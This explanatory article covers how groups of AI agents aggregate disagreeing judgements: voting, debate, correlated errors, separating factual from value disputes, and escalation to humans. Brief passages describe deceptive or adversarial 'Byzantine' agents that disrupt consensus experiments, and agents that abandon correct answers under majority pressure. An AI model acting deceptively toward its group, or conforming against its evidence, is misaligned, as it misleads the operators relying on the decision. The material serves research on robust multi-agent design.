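# Reaching decisions among AI agents that disagree about facts and values

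## What AI agents disagree about and what a group decision needs

Group decision-making among AI agents is the task of turning several agents' judgements of one case into a single decision. An agent here is an AI system that gives a judgement, usually with reasons. It may also use tools or keep a memory between tasks, and most current agents run on large language models. Developers assign several agents to the same case so that the agents can check one another, cover more evidence or bring different priorities, and the agents often return different answers. An aggregation rule combines those answers into one group judgement. Majority voting is the most familiar rule, and averaging the agents' probabilities is another.

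Consensus means all the agents end with the same judgement. A group can decide without it, as a court does when its judges split five to four. Designers of multi-agent systems have mostly treated disagreement as a defect to be removed by voting or further discussion. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, accept this approach for tasks where disagreement comes from noise or bad reasoning. They object to it when a case depends on values, because the disagreement may be inherent in the case and more discussion may only hide it.

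### What an agent reports

Suppose several agents advise a dam operator on whether to release water tonight, ahead of a possible storm. The shortest report an agent can give is its decision, release or hold. It can add a credence, the probability it gives to a claim, such as 0.30 that heavy rain will fall. It can also add its reasons and its confidence, meaning how sure it is that its own judgement is sound.

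Two agents can have the same credence in a claim but different confidence in that credence. One agent may put the chance of rain at 0.50 because ten good forecasts agree on that figure, while another puts it at 0.50 because it has no forecast at all. A new radar image should change the second agent's credence much more.

Wawer and Chudziak represent an agent's report on a case as a list of four items, ⟨r, d, v, γ⟩: a reasoning trace, a decision, a profile of the agent's values or perspective, and a confidence score. In their work on content moderation, the decision was whether to keep or remove a post. Their list has no separate place for a credence in a particular claim, which the dam operator would need because the choice depends on the rain. They treat the reasoning trace as a justification that others can inspect, not as a proof. They consider it indispensable because a vote alone does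 not show whether the agents misread the case or weighed the same considerations differently.

### Three sources of disagreement

An agent's world model is what it takes to be true or likely, including what it expects each action to cause. Two agents at the dam may disagree about the chance of rain, how fast the river will rise, or whether the gates will open fully. *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* (2025) notes that agents can reach contradictory conclusions even from the same starting information.

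Some disputes that look like matters of preference also belong here. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) studies agents that had to agree on moves across a grid. It separates factual disagreements (what a cell contains, whether a move is legal) from non-factual ones (how to label rows and columns, which direction to take). With a strong model as the starting agent, the odds of a factual disagreement were about 41% lower, while non-factual disagreements became more common as capability rose. The paper counts direction as non-factual, but two agents with the same goal that disagree about the next step usually disagree about where that step leads, which is a difference in world models even though no one can settle it by looking at the grid.

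An agent's values are how good or bad it considers each outcome, regardless of how likely that outcome is. Two agents with the same forecast can give opposite advice if one minds flooded farmland downstream much more than the other. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) measured such differences between models in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They generated over 300,000 user requests that each set two values against each other. In one, a user asks for a paragraph promising a company's board, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will cut IT costs by 50%. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered, and an automated rater scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6. At least one pair of models differed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000.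 Claude models tended to prioritise ethical responsibility, while Gemini models tended to prioritise emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok tended to prioritise efficiency.

The researchers wrote the requests to force a clash, so these counts do not measure how often models clash in ordinary use. Not all of the divergence is about values, either. When three models judged whether answers complied with OpenAI's published specification, they agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement), and much of their disagreement came from interpreting the same principles differently. The agents' values also cannot be assumed to match the public's. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) uses disagreement among agents to predict when human reviewers may be useful, but explicitly declines to equate that disagreement with disagreement about values among people.

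An agent malfunctions when it does not work as intended, whether or not others agree with its output. This is different from being wrong. An agent that gives rain a credence of 0.30 has not malfunctioned just because it rains. If its weather feed has failed, however, it is malfunctioning even if the night stays dry. A malfunction can distort an agent's world model, as a failed feed does, or its values, as when faulty training leaves it indifferent to a harm that its developers meant it to avoid.

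Computer scientists use a related term, Byzantine agent, for one that may behave in any way, including deceptively. The name comes from a puzzle about Byzantine generals who must agree on a plan by messenger while some of them are traitors. Some researchers also include agents that make honest errors. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) call an agent Byzantine if in some round it departs from ideal behaviour and sends its neighbours unreliable information. This includes adversarial agents, which ignore the protocol, and faulty ones, which follow it but hallucinate, miscalculate or lack the ability. In their experiments the faulty agents were weaker models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo working beside GPT-4o mini. The other agents cannot tell an honest mistake from sabotage by reading the message, so there is some reason for a method that protects against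 one to cover both. But the definition assumes that a question has a correct answer, as every question in that study did. The question of how much flooded farmland matters has no such answer, so an agent should not count as Byzantine just because its values are unusual.

### Why agreement is a different goal

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, studied agreement almost in isolation. Each agent began with a random number between 0 and 50 and had no stake in which number the group chose. The agents exchanged proposals and justifications for up to 50 rounds, but the game stopped early if two thirds of them voted to end it. A run ended in valid consensus if all the honest agents held the same number and one of them had started with it. It ended in invalid consensus if the agents voted to stop without meeting that condition, and in no consensus if the rounds ran out.

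In 600 runs without Byzantine agents, only 41.6% reached valid consensus. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, reached it in 67.4% of its runs, and the smaller, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8%. Both are small models from one family, so the figures may be a poor guide to stronger ones. The game's design matters more here than the score. No number in the game was better than any other, so even a group that reached consensus every time would have shown that it could coordinate, but not whether its judgement was good.

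Even when a question has a right answer, agreement can be a poor guide to it. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, polled language models on five benchmarks and found no consistent gain in accuracy over a single answer, even with 25 times the computation. They contrast this with mathematics and code, where an external check can filter out wrong answers. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning* explains that such polls can fail because the models often make the same mistakes.

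Discussion can lead agents to agree while they lose sight of relevant facts. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, broke contested moral cases and news issues into short factual statements, marked as critical those whose omission could change the judgement, and gave each agent some of the facts and an initial stance. After each of three rounds of discussion, they checked which facts still appeared in the agents' answers. The agents' stances converged while facts dropped out. In the worst condition, with GPT-4.1 agents discussing news issues, the group-wide retention score for critical facts fell by about 72%. With Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5, it fell by roughly 22% to 38%. A fact counted as lost when it no longer appeared in the answers, so some of the decline may reflect shorter answers, but a decision-maker who sees only the last round would still miss those facts.

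A conflict can also go unnoticed before anyone discusses it. *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (2026) describes tests in which worker agents read documents and passed summaries to a lead agent. Lead agents flagged 72.2% of conflicts when both contradictory claims were in one worker's report, but 17.1% when the claims were in separate reports. If an operator hears of no disagreement, the agents may agree, or the lead agent may have failed to compare their reports.

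### Five agents and a dam

In a numerical version of the dam example, five agents, A to E, advise on whether to release water tonight. Overtopping, when water runs over the top of the dam, counts as a loss of 1. A release is certain to cause a loss of t, such as damage to fields downstream and water that the operator can no longer use. We assume that heavy rain will overtop the dam if the operator holds the water back, but not if the operator releases it.

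An agent with credence p in heavy rain then expects a loss of p × 1 = p from holding and a loss of t from releasing, so it favours release when p is greater than t. Its t expresses its values, because t is how bad the agent considers a release compared with an overtopping.

| Agent | Credence in heavy rain (p) | Loss from release (t) | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.20 | Release |
| B | 0.25 | 0.40 | Hold |
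| C | 0.35 | 0.40 | Hold |
| D | 0.60 | 0.40 | Release |
| E | 0.02 | 0.20 | Hold |

Hydrologists call this threshold the cost–loss ratio. Matte, Boucher and colleagues (2017), in *Moving beyond the cost–loss ratio*, report that their field most often uses it to value forecasts for early flood warning, and criticise it for leaving out risk aversion, the willingness to pay extra to avoid a gamble. Instead of counting money directly, they use the utility function μ(c) = −exp(−Ac)/A, where c is the outcome and a larger positive A means more aversion to risk. If the losses at the dam were sums of money, this function would move the threshold from t to (e^(At) − 1)/(e^A − 1). For t = 0.40 and A = 1 that is about 0.29, so agent C, with its credence of 0.35, would switch to release. The losses in the table already include any risk aversion, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

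The agents vote three to two for holding, but the reasons for disagreement differ between pairs. C thinks heavy rain is more likely than A does, yet C would hold and A would release, because C counts a release as twice as bad. C and D have the same values and differ only in their credence. A's values match E's, but E's credence of 0.02 comes from a rain feed that has stopped updating. E is malfunctioning, although its arithmetic and values are sound.

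Averaging all five reports gives the same advice as the vote:

- average p = (0.30 + 0.25 + 0.35 + 0.60 + 0.02) / 5 = 0.304
- average t = (0.20 + 0.40 + 0.40 + 0.40 + 0.20) / 5 = 0.32

Since 0.304 is below 0.32, the group holds. If the operator removes E altogether, the averages become 0.375 and 0.35, and the group releases, while a vote among the remaining four ties at two to two. The operator could also discard E's credence but keep its values, because a frozen feed has no bearing on how bad a release would be. The group would then compare 0.375 with 0.32 and release by a wider margin. Averaging has other defects, but here the result depends on one broken input. With a working feed, any credence above 0.10 from E would have changed the five-agent average result to release, and any credence above 0.20 would have changed E's vote and therefore the majority.

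Something similar happened at the Taum Sauk pumped-storage plant in Missouri on 14 December 2005, when the upper reservoir overtopped during pumping and its embankment gave way. Hendron, Ehasz and Paul (2006) investigated the failure for the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission in *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach*. The control system took the average of several pressure sensors as the water level. The sensors hung in a plastic pipe that was not firmly anchored to the reservoir's concrete face, and the pipe had shifted, so they read too low. Staff noticed the movement in October and set the pumps to stop 2 feet lower. On 13 December a separate gauge in the power plant read 4.2 feet higher than the average. The next morning the display showed 1,593.7 feet as the last pump stopped, although water had already passed the lowest point of the wall, at about 1,597 feet.

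The plant also had two backup probes. Originally either could stop the pumps, but a later change to the control logic required both to be wet for sixty seconds, and the higher probe hung above the lowest point of the wall. In the dam example, E's figure stands out because the other four agents disagree with it. The outlier at Taum Sauk was much nearer the truth than the averaged sensor readings, because those sensors shared a fault, so an operator who discarded it would have lost the best evidence available.

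The operator therefore has to answer some questions before applying any formula to the five reports. Should E's report count at all, and if its credence is excluded, should its values still count? Should D, which gives the highest chance of rain, have more influence than B if D has forecast better in the past? What evidence, besides its disagreement, would justify calling E broken? If the remaining agents split two to two, or the averages differ by only 0.025, should the group decide tonight or pass the case to a human?

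## Collecting judgements: separate answers, debate and shared errors

The dam operator should save all five reports before any agent reads another's. Each report should include the agent's credence in heavy rain, its loss from release, its reasons, and the data it used, with the time of the latest reading. The agents can still debate afterwards, but nobody can work out from a finished debate what each agent would have concluded alone. In the discussions that Wan and colleagues ran, critical facts disappeared from the agents' answers within three rounds. Saving the first answers would have kept every fact an agent mentioned at the start.

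Having agents answer separately first can also improve the decision. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) ran debates among three agents. By default the agents spoke in turn, so an agent could read earlier answers before forming its own. When every agent first drafted an answer alone, scores rose by up to 3.3%. A second design, in which the agents refined solutions over several rounds but communicated less, raised scores by up to 7.4%. Typical gains are probably smaller than these maximums.

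Keeping agents apart stops them from copying one another, but it does not make their errors independent. If A, B and C all rely on the same wrong forecast, they will all be wrong, however carefully the operator separates them.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published his jury theorem, which covers groups voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them right. The theorem assumes that each voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that the voters' errors are independent. Under these conditions, a majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

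Suppose five independent agents are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

- exactly three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360
- all five right: 0.7⁵ = 0.168

If five agents judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 83.7% of the time. With fifteen such agents, the figure is 95.0%. Voting lowers accuracy when each agent is usually wrong. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 31.7% of the time.

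Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove a version of Condorcet's jury theorem for questions with more than two answers. In this version, an agent may be wrong more often than right, as long as it gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. For agents that are right with probability p above one half, they show that a majority of N is right with probability at least 1 − exp(−2N(p − ½)²). These guarantees are weak for small groups. With five agents that are each right 70% of the time, the bound is only 33%, while the exact probability is 83.7%.

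At the dam, the theorem could apply to the question of whether heavy rain will fall, but not to the vote on releasing water, because A and C can give opposite advice without either making a mistake.

### How many votes correlated agents are worth

Errors are correlated when agents make them together more often than they would by chance. The correlation r is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the agents always fail on the same questions.

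The cost of correlation is easiest to see with averages. If one reading has variance σ², the average of n independent readings has variance σ²/n. If every pair of readings has correlation r, the variance of the average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. This equals the variance from m independent readings when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Statisticians call m Kish's effective sample size, and *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) uses it to count effective votes. Five agents with r = 0.5 count as about 1.67 votes. As n grows, m approaches 1/r, so any number of agents with r = 0.5 counts as at most two votes.

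Measured correlations are near that level. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, measured how strongly errors correlate between repeated answers from one model, between models of one family, and between models of different families. The formula turns those measurements into effective votes:

| Source of the five answers | Correlation r | Effective votes | Limit with any number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
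| One model asked five times | 0.68 | 1.34 | 1.47 |
| Five models from one family | 0.52 | 1.62 | 1.92 |
| Five models from different families | 0.47 | 1.74 | 2.13 |

Bugaud found a similar pattern in 17 models that answer questions about images. The average correlation was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. From the number of separate patterns that account for the models' errors, he estimated that the 17 models were equivalent to 2.86 independent voters. Five of the 17 belonged to one family, so an ordinary vote gave that family's mistakes extra influence. An operator can limit this, for example by giving each family one vote.

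The formula describes an average, and r alone does not determine how often a majority is right. Suppose five agents are each right 70% of the time. If they all give one shared answer on half the questions and answer independently on the rest, r is 0.5 and the majority is right 76.8% of the time. In Liu's model, some questions are harder than others for every agent. With the same accuracy and r, and only two possible answers, the majority is right 71.9% of the time, barely better than one agent.

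Adding agents may never remove the remaining error. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, model each agent's error as depending partly on a difficulty that all agents share and partly on its own noise. With accuracy α and correlation ρ between the agents' hidden scores, the error rate of an infinitely large group cannot fall below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ),

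where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For α = 0.7 and ρ = 0.5 this is 22.9%, compared with 30% for one agent. The limit holds even for the best possible way of combining the answers. The ρ here is not the same as r, because a hidden correlation of 0.5 produces a lower correlation between the errors themselves.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models without internet access 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

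In the study by Manrique and colleagues, majority voting beat 11 of the 15 models, whose average score was 0.746, so an operator who chose a model at random would usually have done worse than the vote. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, which is true for an operator who already knows which model is best.

They also write that the models collectively "know" the answer, because on nearly every question at least one of them was right. This is weak evidence, since at least one of fifteen agents guessing at random among four options would be right on 98.7% of questions (1 − 0.75¹⁵). The models were not guessing at random, but some of the lone right answers were probably luck, and no method of combining answers could reliably pick those out.

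The models' errors on some of the hardest questions had little to do with legal reasoning. A few of these questions depended on a document that the prompt did not include or on a ruling too recent for the models' training data. In others the right option was "both" or "none of the above", which the models tended to avoid. All 15 models lacked the same information, so polling more models would not have supplied it.

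### When agreement is a good check

Liu found much stronger evidence for agreement. Four models from different developers (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) each solved a problem once without seeing the others' work. Liu then compared the panel's accuracy on all problems with its accuracy on problems where all four models agreed:

| Test | Accuracy on all problems | Accuracy when all four agreed |
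|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 36.9% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 45.8% | 70.2% |

The four models agreed on 85% of the MATH-500 problems, so the check covered most of the test. The exact percentages may be unreliable, because the overall scores on GPQA and MMLU-Pro look low for models of this strength and the study is a single-author preprint. However, the gap between mathematics and the other subjects has a clear explanation.

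A wrong calculation can end in almost any number, so models that fail on a mathematics problem usually give different wrong answers. On a multiple-choice question they have only a few wrong options to choose from, and they may also share a misconception. On GPQA, for example, all four models gave a thermochemical quantity in the unit that textbooks use by default.

Liu gives a formula for how often a whole panel agrees on the same wrong answer. It multiplies the chance that all M models are wrong by s^M, where s is the chance that a model that errs gives the popular wrong answer. For five models with 70% accuracy and a correlation of r = 0.5 between their errors, the chance that all five are wrong is 10.6%, compared with 0.24% if their errors were independent.

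With only two possible answers, s is 1, so if all five agents are wrong, they agree, and a unanimous answer is right 81% of the time. If only half of all errors land on the popular wrong answer, s is 0.5, the chance of a shared error falls to 0.33%, and a unanimous answer is right more than 99% of the time. A rule such as "act if all five agree" is therefore much less reliable for a yes-or-no question about rain than for a calculation with many possible results.

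This explains part of the difference between the mathematics and legal results, but the two studies also measured different things. Manrique and colleagues compared a vote on every question with the best single model, while Liu's most striking figures cover only the problems on which the models agreed. Unanimous answers were usually right in the legal test too. All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all 15 were wrong on 5, so at least 95% of their unanimous answers were correct. The legal models also varied much more in strength, with scores from 0.577 to 0.905. Liu acknowledges that voting does not beat the best model when the models on a panel differ greatly in strength.

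Using different models helped in Liu's tests. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, one answer from each of the four models gave 70.0% accuracy, while 32 answers from one model gave 43.3%, a difference of eight problems. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found no consistent gain from much larger polls, as one would expect if models share errors. An operator who can collect five answers should therefore usually ask five different models, and check that they do not all depend on the same weather feed.

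### Why debate may add nothing to a vote

In multi-agent debate, agents answer, read one another's answers, and revise over one or more rounds. The group usually votes at the end, so a good result may come from the debate or merely from the vote. Choi and colleagues separate the two with a mathematical model in which each agent places weights on the possible answers. In a case with five identical agents, the argument runs as follows:

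1. Each agent puts a weight of 7 on the right answer and 3 on the wrong one, so it answers correctly with probability 7/10.
2. All five agents answer. On average 3.5 of them are right.
3. Each agent adds 1 to the weight of an answer for every agent that gave it, including itself. If c agents were right, its new chance of answering correctly is (7 + c)/15.
4. Since c averages 3.5, this chance averages (7 + 3.5)/15 = 0.70, which is where it started.

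The same cancellation happens with any weights and any number of identical agents. If an agent's total weight is S and its chance of being right is p, then after it sees n answers, its average chance of being right is (pS + np)/(S + n), which equals p. This makes the chance a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value. A particular debate may move the agents towards or away from the truth, but these movements cancel out on average.

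Debate can make a majority vote less accurate even when each agent's average accuracy stays the same, because it makes the agents' errors more correlated. In the example, a majority of the first answers is right 83.7% of the time. After one round of debate, in which the same chance results affect all the agents, a new vote is right 82.6% of the time. If the agents' starting weights are 0.7 and 0.3, so that other agents' answers sway them more easily, the figure falls to 78.0%.

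The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it listens to, including itself. Choi and colleagues show that this holds when identical agents all see one another, when each agent sees only its own answers, and when the group splits into separate cliques of identical agents. It can fail when three agents are arranged in a line and see only their neighbours. For agents with different beliefs, Choi and colleagues prove the weaker result that the expected value of a group-level measure stays constant, even though individual agents' beliefs can drift.

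A more important assumption is that every answer carries the same weight, whether right or wrong. The agents in the model count answers and never check the reasons behind them. The theorem therefore shows that agents gain nothing on average by counting one another's answers, but it does not show what they could gain by finding a mistake in an argument. Experiments are needed to test whether real agents do more than count.

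Choi and colleagues tested groups of five agents on seven benchmarks covering arithmetic, knowledge, common sense and preferences between answers. Averaged over the seven, voting without debate did best:

| Model | One agent | Vote of five, no debate | Best debate format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% |

The arithmetic benchmark has a large effect on these averages. On it, the Qwen agents scored 99.0% by voting and 76.0% after two rounds of debate in which each agent saw all the others' answers. Without arithmetic, Qwen's averages are nearly equal, at 73.2% for voting and 73.4% for that debate format, while Llama still does better with voting. The results support the claim that debate often adds little, but they do not show that it is generally harmful.

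### Agents that give up right answers

In the Qwen arithmetic test, too, some agents almost certainly replaced right answers with wrong ones, because the vote of first answers was right on nearly every question and the score then fell to 76.0%. On grade-school mathematics problems, the score fell from 94.0% for a vote to 83.3% after five rounds.

One possible cause is conformity, in which an agent moves towards the majority because it is the majority. The longer prompts that a debate produces may also make a small model less accurate. Debate lowered the score much less with a larger version of Qwen, which scored 94.3% on the same kind of problem by voting and 93.7% after five rounds of debate.

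The weight model shows how majority pressure could work. Suppose an agent starts with a weight of 7 for the right answer and 3 for the wrong one. It gives the right answer, then sees four agents give the wrong one. Its chance of answering correctly falls from 0.70 to 8/15, or 0.53. If the same thing happens again, the chance falls to 9/20, or 0.45, and the agent is now more likely to give the majority's answer than the right one, even though it has only learned how many agents disagree with it.

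Estornell and Liu found in 2024 that debates among similar agents tend to settle on the initial majority's answer, as reported in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Agents were agreeable in a different way when Kaesberg and colleagues let them approve as many answers as they liked. The agents often approved every answer, and 59% of these debates ended without a decision.

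Following the majority is often sensible when a question has a right answer, because a majority of competent agents is right more often than one agent. Choi and colleagues tried two debate rules based on this. Under one, an agent kept its answer if it matched the last majority, and under the other, it adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. Both rules made debate more accurate, with averages of about 76% for Qwen when every agent saw all the others, but neither beat the 76.9% from voting without debate.

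For values, conformity loses information. Suppose agent A raises its loss from release from 0.20 to 0.40 because B, C and D all use 0.40. Its credence of 0.30 is now below its threshold, so it switches to hold, and the majority for hold grows from 3–2 to 4–1. No agent has learned anything new about the rain or the farmland, but the operator would see a clearer majority and could mistake it for stronger evidence.

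### When debate helps

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, start from the same martingale result and ask what a debate must do to beat a vote. They divide questions into three groups according to the first answers, and track what the debate does to each. Suppose a panel answers 100 questions:

- On 70 questions the vote is right. The debate spoils 4 of them.
- On 15 questions the vote is wrong but at least one agent is right. The debate recovers 6.
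- On 15 questions no agent is right. The debate finds 1 new right answer.

The net gain is 6 + 1 − 4, or 3 questions. For debate to be worthwhile, some agent usually has to propose the right answer, and the final step has to select it even when most agents prefer another.

In the legal test, the vote was right on 84.3% of the questions. On another 14.1%, the vote was wrong but at least one model was right. If debate produced no new answers, it would have to correct those wrong votes at about six times the rate at which it overturned right ones to break even. Some of the outvoted right answers were lucky guesses, which would make that rate harder to reach.

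Zhao and colleagues give an exact condition for recovering a right answer that only a minority holds. The extra support from checking the answers must exceed the majority's lead, including any initial bias the model has towards the majority's answer. At the dam, four agents might expect little rain while D points to a new radar image. Debate helps if the others open the image and assess it, but not if they only note that D is outnumbered. The final step could audit the agents' reasoning instead of counting their conclusions.

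The ability to check answers seems to depend on the model. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B scored almost no higher with debate than with voting, while the newer Qwen3-4B consistently did better with debate. Across eight test sets, Qwen3-4B averaged 71.6% with a vote among 20 answers and 74.8% with ordinary debate. Most of that gain came from one set of 60 moral questions, where the score rose from 30% to 50%. On the other seven sets, it averaged 77.5% with voting and 78.3% with debate.

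Zhu and colleagues tested two changes that could break the symmetry in the martingale argument. The first makes the opening answers more varied by sampling ten and keeping the five that cover the most distinct possibilities. This raised the share of questions with at least one right opening answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 90% for Llama 3.1 8B. The final result did not always improve, and on the full MMLU knowledge test this change alone scored lower than a plain vote for both models. An operator who uses the method should save the original ten answers, because choosing for variety makes rare mistakes look more common than they are.

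In the second change, each agent states how sure it is on a scale from 0 to 10, and the others take that into account. Zhu and colleagues prove that an agent's expected belief in the right answer then rises with each round, provided that more confident answers are more often right. Language models tend to be overconfident, so the researchers trained the agents to give realistic scores and to use the scores of others. With both changes, debate beat plain voting in all 16 comparisons, by 0.2 to 7.1 percentage points. The training used questions with known answers. An operator could do something similar with past forecasts of rain, but not with how much flooded farmland matters, because that question has no known answer to train on.

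### Voting and consensus by type of task

After a discussion, a group can vote among several proposals or keep refining one proposal until enough agents accept it. Kaesberg and colleagues call the second method consensus, even when it requires only a simple majority. They compared four voting rules with three consensus rules and kept the rest of the setup the same. The agents were three copies of Llama 3 8B that took on different expert roles. These are their average scores, without approval voting because it so often failed to produce a decision:

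| Test | Type of task | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA | Knowledge | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Reading comprehension | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| StrategyQA | Multi-step reasoning | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR | Long murder mysteries | 54.8 | 28.4 |

Kaesberg and colleagues count SQuAD 2.0, MuSR and StrategyQA as reasoning tasks. On average, consensus was 2.8 points better on knowledge tasks and voting was 13.2 points better on reasoning tasks. Voting's advantage comes almost entirely from SQuAD 2.0 and MuSR, because the two methods were practically equal on StrategyQA. The 1.3-point difference on GPQA is smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

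One proposed explanation is that consensus helps with knowledge because several agents check the same statement, while voting helps with reasoning because it keeps different lines of thought open. Results on SQuAD 2.0 support part of this explanation. Voting did better on questions with an answer in the text, while consensus did better on questions without one, and stricter agreement rules did best on the latter.

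On StrategyQA, accuracy tended to fall slightly with more rounds of discussion before the vote, although it jumped at the tenth round. Adding agents improved accuracy slightly. For the operator at the dam, a short exchange about a disputed sensor reading is easier to justify than a long discussion of the whole decision.

### When discussion stalls

A discussion may also end without agreement. In the number-agreement game that Berdoz and colleagues ran, even with no hostile agent, the rate of valid consensus fell from 46.6% for groups of four to 33.3% for groups of sixteen. Most of the groups that failed ran out of rounds, and few settled on an invalid number.

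Even with no hostile agents present, warning groups using Qwen3-14B that there might be some reduced the share of runs reaching valid consensus from 75.4% to 59.1%. When the researchers added one to four hostile agents to eight honest ones, the hostile agents mostly prevented agreement and rarely steered the group to a bad value. The hostile agents all followed the same strategy, so other attacks could have different effects.

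These were small models with no reason to prefer one number over another, whereas agents that disagree about farmland and flood risk have reasons to keep their positions. Before the discussion starts, the operator should limit the number of rounds and choose a fallback rule. If the agents still disagree after the last round, the operator can apply that rule to their saved first answers.

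## Finding out whether a dispute is about facts or values

Once the operator has saved the agents' first answers, the next step is to find out what the agents disagree about. The operator can already use the reports from the dam to separate disputes about facts from disputes about values, because each agent gives its credence and its loss from release as separate numbers.

### The substitution test

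The operator gives every agent the same credence, keeps each agent's own values, and works out what each would advise. Any disagreement that remains comes from values. The operator then gives every agent the same loss from release, keeps each agent's own credence, and works out their advice again. Any disagreement that remains this time is factual.

E's credence comes from a dead feed, so the calculation below covers only A to D, whose average credence is 0.375.

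| Agent | Own advice | Advice if all use p = 0.375 | Advice if all use t = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Release | Release | Hold |
| B | Hold | Hold | Hold |
| C | Hold | Hold | Hold |
| D | Release | Hold | Release |

If all four agents use the same credence about the rain, only A favours release, so a dispute about values remains. If they instead assign the same loss to release, only D favours it, so there is also a dispute about facts. The two-to-two split therefore combines two disputes, one between A and the others over the farmland and one between D and the others over the rain.

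A and D give the same advice but disagree about both questions. A would release because it gives the damage less weight, and D because it expects more rain. If they shared either number in the table, one of them would switch to hold. The test is therefore also worth running on agents that give the same advice.

The result depends on which shared number the operator picks, so the operator should try a range of plausible ones. If all four agents put the chance of rain below 0.20, they would all hold, and above 0.40 they would all release. A's unusual values affect its advice only when the chance is between those figures. If all four put the loss from release at 0.20, they would all release, because even B's credence is higher. If they all put the chance of rain at 0.70 after seeing the next radar image, they would all release, and nobody would need to settle the question of the farmland tonight.

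A value dispute can also contain a factual one. Agent A may put the loss from release at 0.20 because it expects the water to reach only a few fields, even though it cares about each field as much as agent C does. The test would wrongly label this a difference in values. To check, the operator can ask both agents to restate their losses assuming the same flooded area and the same amount of lost water.

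If the agents report only their decisions, the operator has to ask them again and state the assumption in the question. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) used a related method to measure values in medicine. They wrote 50 clinical cases, each with two medically reasonable recommendations, and tagged each recommendation for whether it promoted or violated four values: the patient's autonomy, the patient's interests, avoiding harm, and justice. Twelve language models and 25 physicians chose between the recommendations. All of them read the same description of each case, so the researchers treated different choices as evidence of different values.

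They then estimated how much weight each model gave to each value. If p is the share of the time that a model picks the first recommendation, their formula is

log(p / (1 − p)) = Σ w_v Δ_v,

where Δ_v is how much better the first recommendation serves value v than the second, and w_v is the weight to be estimated. For 10 of the 12 models, the choices did not fit equal weights.

Models given the same description can still have different credences. In a psychiatric emergency, two models may give autonomy the same weight but disagree about holding a patient against their will, because one assigns a higher probability to the patient coming to harm. A stricter test would state the chance of harm in the description. The tags are also open to dispute, because physicians who retagged the cases agreed with one another only 59% of the time.

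### Four states of agreement and disagreement

Wawer and Chudziak propose a method for agents that give only a decision and written reasons. Software converts each agent's reasons into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and measures how closely each pair of vectors points in the same direction. If the average similarity is above a chosen threshold, the agents count as reasoning alike. They count as agreeing on the conclusion if a large enough share of them support one decision. Together, these two measurements give four states, each with a default action:

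| State | Reasons | Conclusions | Default action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergent agreement | Similar | Same | Decide automatically |
| Divergent agreement | Different | Same | Decide automatically and keep the different explanations |
| Divergent disagreement | Different | Different | Seek more context or discuss again |
| Convergent disagreement | Similar | Different | Pass the case to a human |

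For the last two rows, they argue that agents with different reasons may have understood the case differently, so more context could help. Agents with similar reasons seem to describe the case the same way, so their disagreement more plausibly comes from different values. The actions are defaults that other rules can override. Any case with high risk or a legal requirement goes to a human, while a low-risk case can go through automatically if escalation would cost too much.

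Wawer and Chudziak checked whether the states correspond to anything people also notice. They took 600 online comments from a dataset that preserves each human rater's judgement of how hateful a comment is. Five agents running on the same base model then decided whether to keep or remove each comment. The agents were prompted to focus on harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law.

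| State | Comments | Mean human disagreement (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Divergent agreement | 118 | 0.351 |
| Convergent agreement | 24 | 0.638 |
| Divergent disagreement | 382 | 0.751 |
| Convergent disagreement | 76 | 0.782 |

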